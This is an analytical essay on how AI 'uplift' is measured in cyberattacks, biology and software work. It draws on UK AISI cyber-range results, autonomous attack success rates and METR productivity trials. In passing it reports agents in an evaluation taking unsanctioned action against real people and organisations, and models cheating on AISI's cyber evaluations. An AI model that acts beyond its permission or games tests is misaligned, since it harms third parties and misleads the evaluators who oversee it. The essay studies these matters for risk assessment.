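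The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, seems to have drawn on both traditions. According to *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025), AISI began with public "capture the flag" challenges, in which players break into a small system to find hidden text. It then moved to more realistic simulated networks, called cyber ranges, partly to meet the needs of AI risk modelling. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* describes one of these ranges as modelled on an enterprise kill chain.

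The chain therefore seems to have been invented independently in each field. The word "uplift" more likely spread from one AI risk to another, since Vaccaro and colleagues apply it to both cyberattacks and biological weapons, though this is inferred from the similar usage. The worry behind the word is older. Security specialists have used the term "script kiddies" since the 1990s for people who run attack programs they don't understand, so their concern about de-skilling didn't have to come from biology.

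### Thirty-two steps

AISI's cyber range "The Last Ones" simulates a company network with about 20 computers. An attack on it takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network, so the steps don't include getting in. AISI controls all the computers, so it can record how far each attempt gets, whereas biology has no comparable record of a whole project. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups the steps into nine milestones for scoring.

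AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* and *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* report the results for this range and a second one, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an industrial control system. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts for a third, harder range, "Zero Energy".

| Reported in 2026 | Range | Model | Successful runs |
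|---|---|---|---|
| April | The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 |
| April | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| May | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| May | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| May | Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
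| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

In April, Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. Three of its ten attempts completed all 32, so the other seven must have averaged about 18. The average of 22 therefore combines complete successes with attempts that got stuck, on average, a little past the middle.

As with Anthropic's chains of accurate answers, small gains in reliability add up. If all 32 steps were independent and equally hard, raising the success rate per step from 96.3% to 98.4% would raise the chance of finishing from 30% to 60%. (The rise from three successes to six is weak evidence by itself. If the two versions were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large in the newer one's favour almost one time in five.)

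Measuring every step doesn't help with steps that a model never reaches. In April, Mythos Preview failed to complete the Cooling Tower test, but AISI noted that it had got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network. That was the binding barrier, and until a model got past it, the test couldn't show whether the model could attack industrial equipment.

### A network with no planned route

GPT-5.6 Sol later achieved the best result on The Last Ones, ahead of Claude Mythos 5, according to The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. It then failed every attempt at Zero Energy, which two newer models solved in every run they completed. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve of its runs, so its true success rate in this setting is unlikely to be below about 78%. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that the range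 took five months to design, build and secure, and that a model solved it the first time AISI used it.

AISI built The Last Ones around a chain of weaknesses, but Zero Energy has stronger security and, as AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains, no deliberately planted route to compromise. The models found paths that its designers had not intended. This weakens the step model as a tool for forecasting. An analyst who lists the steps of one route and finds a barrier that a model can't pass has learned little if the model can look for another route. The same is true of a human attacker, but an agent can search for days at little cost. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) puts GPT-6.2 Astra's median run at 15.4 hours and $168. (The Jakarta Post's figure of just over five hours may refer to the fastest run.)

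The test was easier than a real attack. A configuration error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended, AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and nobody was watching the network or responding to alarms. According to Help Net Security, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the result does not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, but considered it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own.

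So barriers remain, but some are of a kind that biology mostly lacks. A cell culture may die for reasons nobody understands, but it doesn't detect an attacker and respond, as a security team can. In a simulation without defenders, a model can try again after a failure, whereas a real security team might shut it out after the first failed attempt. AISI's early ranges also had no penalty for setting off alarms, so they didn't measure the effect of this barrier.

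### When there is nobody left to help

AISI gave the models in Zero Energy only an objective. It did not test how much they could help a human attacker, so the result does not measure uplift.

Uplift can still be calculated, but the figure would be odd. Suppose a novice never succeeds at an attack alone, an expert succeeds 60% of the time, and a model always succeeds by itself. If both people are given the model and don't interfere with it, both will always succeed. The uplift is 100 percentage points for the novice and 40 for the expert, even though neither contributed anything. The two figures differ only because the expert was better to begin with. Vaccaro and colleagues propose a second ratio for such cases, called synergy, which divides the result of the person and the model together by the better of their results alone. Here it is 1, meaning that the person and the model together do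 no better than the model alone.

Once a model can complete the chain alone, it is simpler to report the model's own success rate. The distinction between novice and expert uplift then matters much less, because the evaluation measures autonomy rather than assistance. OpenAI describes its highest cyber threshold, Critical, in terms of what a model can do alone. In its safety report on GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI says the model meets this threshold because it can find previously unknown security flaws when given the right tools and access. By contrast, OpenAI's High threshold for biology concerns what a novice could do with a model's help.

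AISI's cyber evaluations still use a human baseline, but as a measure of task difficulty rather than as a control group that shows what would have happened without the model. AISI estimates how long each task in a set of shorter cyber challenges would take an expert, then works out the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that length was 16 minutes. In February 2026, AISI estimated that this length had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024, and two later models exceeded the trend.

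It is also a rough measure. AISI timed people on just over a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. Only six tasks were eight hours or longer, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so the tasks could no longer measure the limit of its ability.

People still matter to the risk, because somebody normally has to choose a target, gain access to a capable model and get past its safeguards. AISI also expects that a person steering the agent could improve the results, so a model's score alone may understate what the two could do together. An autonomous success rate does not measure the marginal risk, because skilled human attackers already exist. If their time limits the number of attacks, a cheap agent could add to the harm even if it only did things they can already do.

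However, autonomy may remove a barrier assumed in uplift trials, which is that someone must intend an attack. In Righetti's model of bioterrorism, the total risk stayed low mainly because so few people would attempt an attack. AISI disclosed an incident in which agents in a routine cyber evaluation took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. A threat model that begins with a malicious person would have left out this kind of incident, and measuring uplift more carefully would not have corrected the omission.

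### Faster programmers, slower projects

In software development, "uplift" usually means how much faster people work with AI. This is much easier to study because the real task is harmless, so researchers don't need a proxy.

METR's 2025 randomised trial involved 16 experienced developers working on large open-source projects, with which they had about five years' experience on average. The developers listed 246 tasks they needed to do anyway, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a 95% interval from about 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to reduce the time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had reduced it by 20%.

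The error in their estimates may be more useful than the slowdown, which was found with tools that are long out of date. Skilled people judged their own work on tasks they had just finished, and they were wrong about whether AI had helped or hindered them. Similar caution is warranted when most participants in Anthropic's biology exercises report that they could not have finished without the model. The biologists could still be right, since their exercises used much newer models and took them outside familiar work.

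METR began a larger trial later in 2025 and published early results in February 2026. Developers who had taken part before now took about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits about 4% less, though the uncertainty ranges for both estimates included no effect. METR thought the true gain was probably larger, because many developers held back tasks that they did not want to do without AI. Some also ran several agents at once, which made it hard to measure how long each task took. People who benefit most from AI are the least willing to join a control group, so trials of this kind will tend to understate the benefit when it is large.

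Even an accurate measure of coding speed can mislead, because somebody normally has to review new code before a project uses it. A team might have programmers who write 10 changes a day and reviewers who can check 12. If an AI tool doubles the programmers' output to 20, the project still gets only 12 changes a day, a gain of 20%, and the review backlog grows by eight a day. The binding barrier has moved from writing to review. If the AI-written changes are harder to check and the reviewers can manage only nine a day, the project will move more slowly than before.

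For work that people do one part after another, computer designers have a formula called Amdahl's law. If AI makes a fraction *f* of the work *s* times as fast, the whole becomes

1 ÷ ((1 − *f*) + *f* ÷ *s*)

times as fast. Suppose coding takes up 40% of a researcher's time. Making it five times as fast speeds up the whole job by only 47%, and even instant coding would speed it up by no more than 67%.

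### Could AI double the pace of AI research?

That limit matters for Anthropic's test of AI research, which is whether there has been a sustained twofold acceleration attributable to AI. AI can't double the pace unless it helps with more than half of the work. If it helps with 80%, it can double the pace by making that part about 2.7 times as fast. The fraction of research that AI can do may therefore matter more than its speed at any one part. A company's engineers could truthfully report that they code five times as fast while the company remained well short of the threshold.

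"Sustained" is a sensible condition, because a single good idea can produce a burst of progress that soon ends. "Attributable" is much harder to satisfy, because progress also depends on how many researchers and computer chips a company has, and both have been growing. No comparable company does the same research without AI, so Anthropic has to estimate how fast progress would have been without it. If Anthropic extends the trend from recent years, when its staff already used AI, the baseline will include part of the effect it is trying to measure. Uplift trials also have a moving baseline, but they can recruit a control group to check it, which isn't possible here.

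The change from assistance to autonomy affects this test less than it affects the trials. A total rate of progress includes work by people, agents or both, so the test would still make sense even if there were no human programmers left to time.

### What changes without the laboratory

| | Biological weapons | Cyberattacks | Coding and AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the baseline clear? | Fairly clear in a trial, but harder to recreate each year | Often missing, with expert time used to measure difficulty | Clear for one task, an estimate for a whole company |
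| Can testers observe success? | Only on a safe substitute | Yes in a simulation, much less so against real defenders | Yes for a finished task, less so for "progress" |
| Does tacit skill still matter? | Yes, including manual skill | Yes, but an agent can acquire some by trying things | Yes, especially knowledge of a particular project |

Success is easiest to observe in cyber, because a computer can check whether the model reached its goal. But the model may have reached it by cheating. In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that exploits a flaw in the test may get credit for an ability it doesn't have, so testers have to read the record of what it did as well as its score. Tests on real systems at least depend less on an invented network. Irregular, a security company that worked with OpenAI, reports in *Assessing GPT-6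 Astra* that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges based on real systems, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

The difference in tacit skill is more surprising, because such skill still matters when everything is text. The models in Zero Energy went beyond reciting what they had read. They formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired tools when something did not work, much as a person learns a craft. A model on a network can try something and see the result itself, whereas a chatbot advising a novice in a laboratory gets no such practice. Nobody has to pass on the know-how that the model on the network needs, though it may be just as hard to put into words as laboratory skill.

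That works best where the agent can learn what it needs by trying things. METR suggested that the developers in its first trial lost time partly because the AI tools lacked unwritten knowledge of their projects, such as what the maintainers expected from a change. Experimenting on the code alone would not reliably reveal those expectations. Zero Energy had no real users and none of the clutter that builds up in an old company network, so it could not test how well an agent copes with an organisation's unwritten habits.
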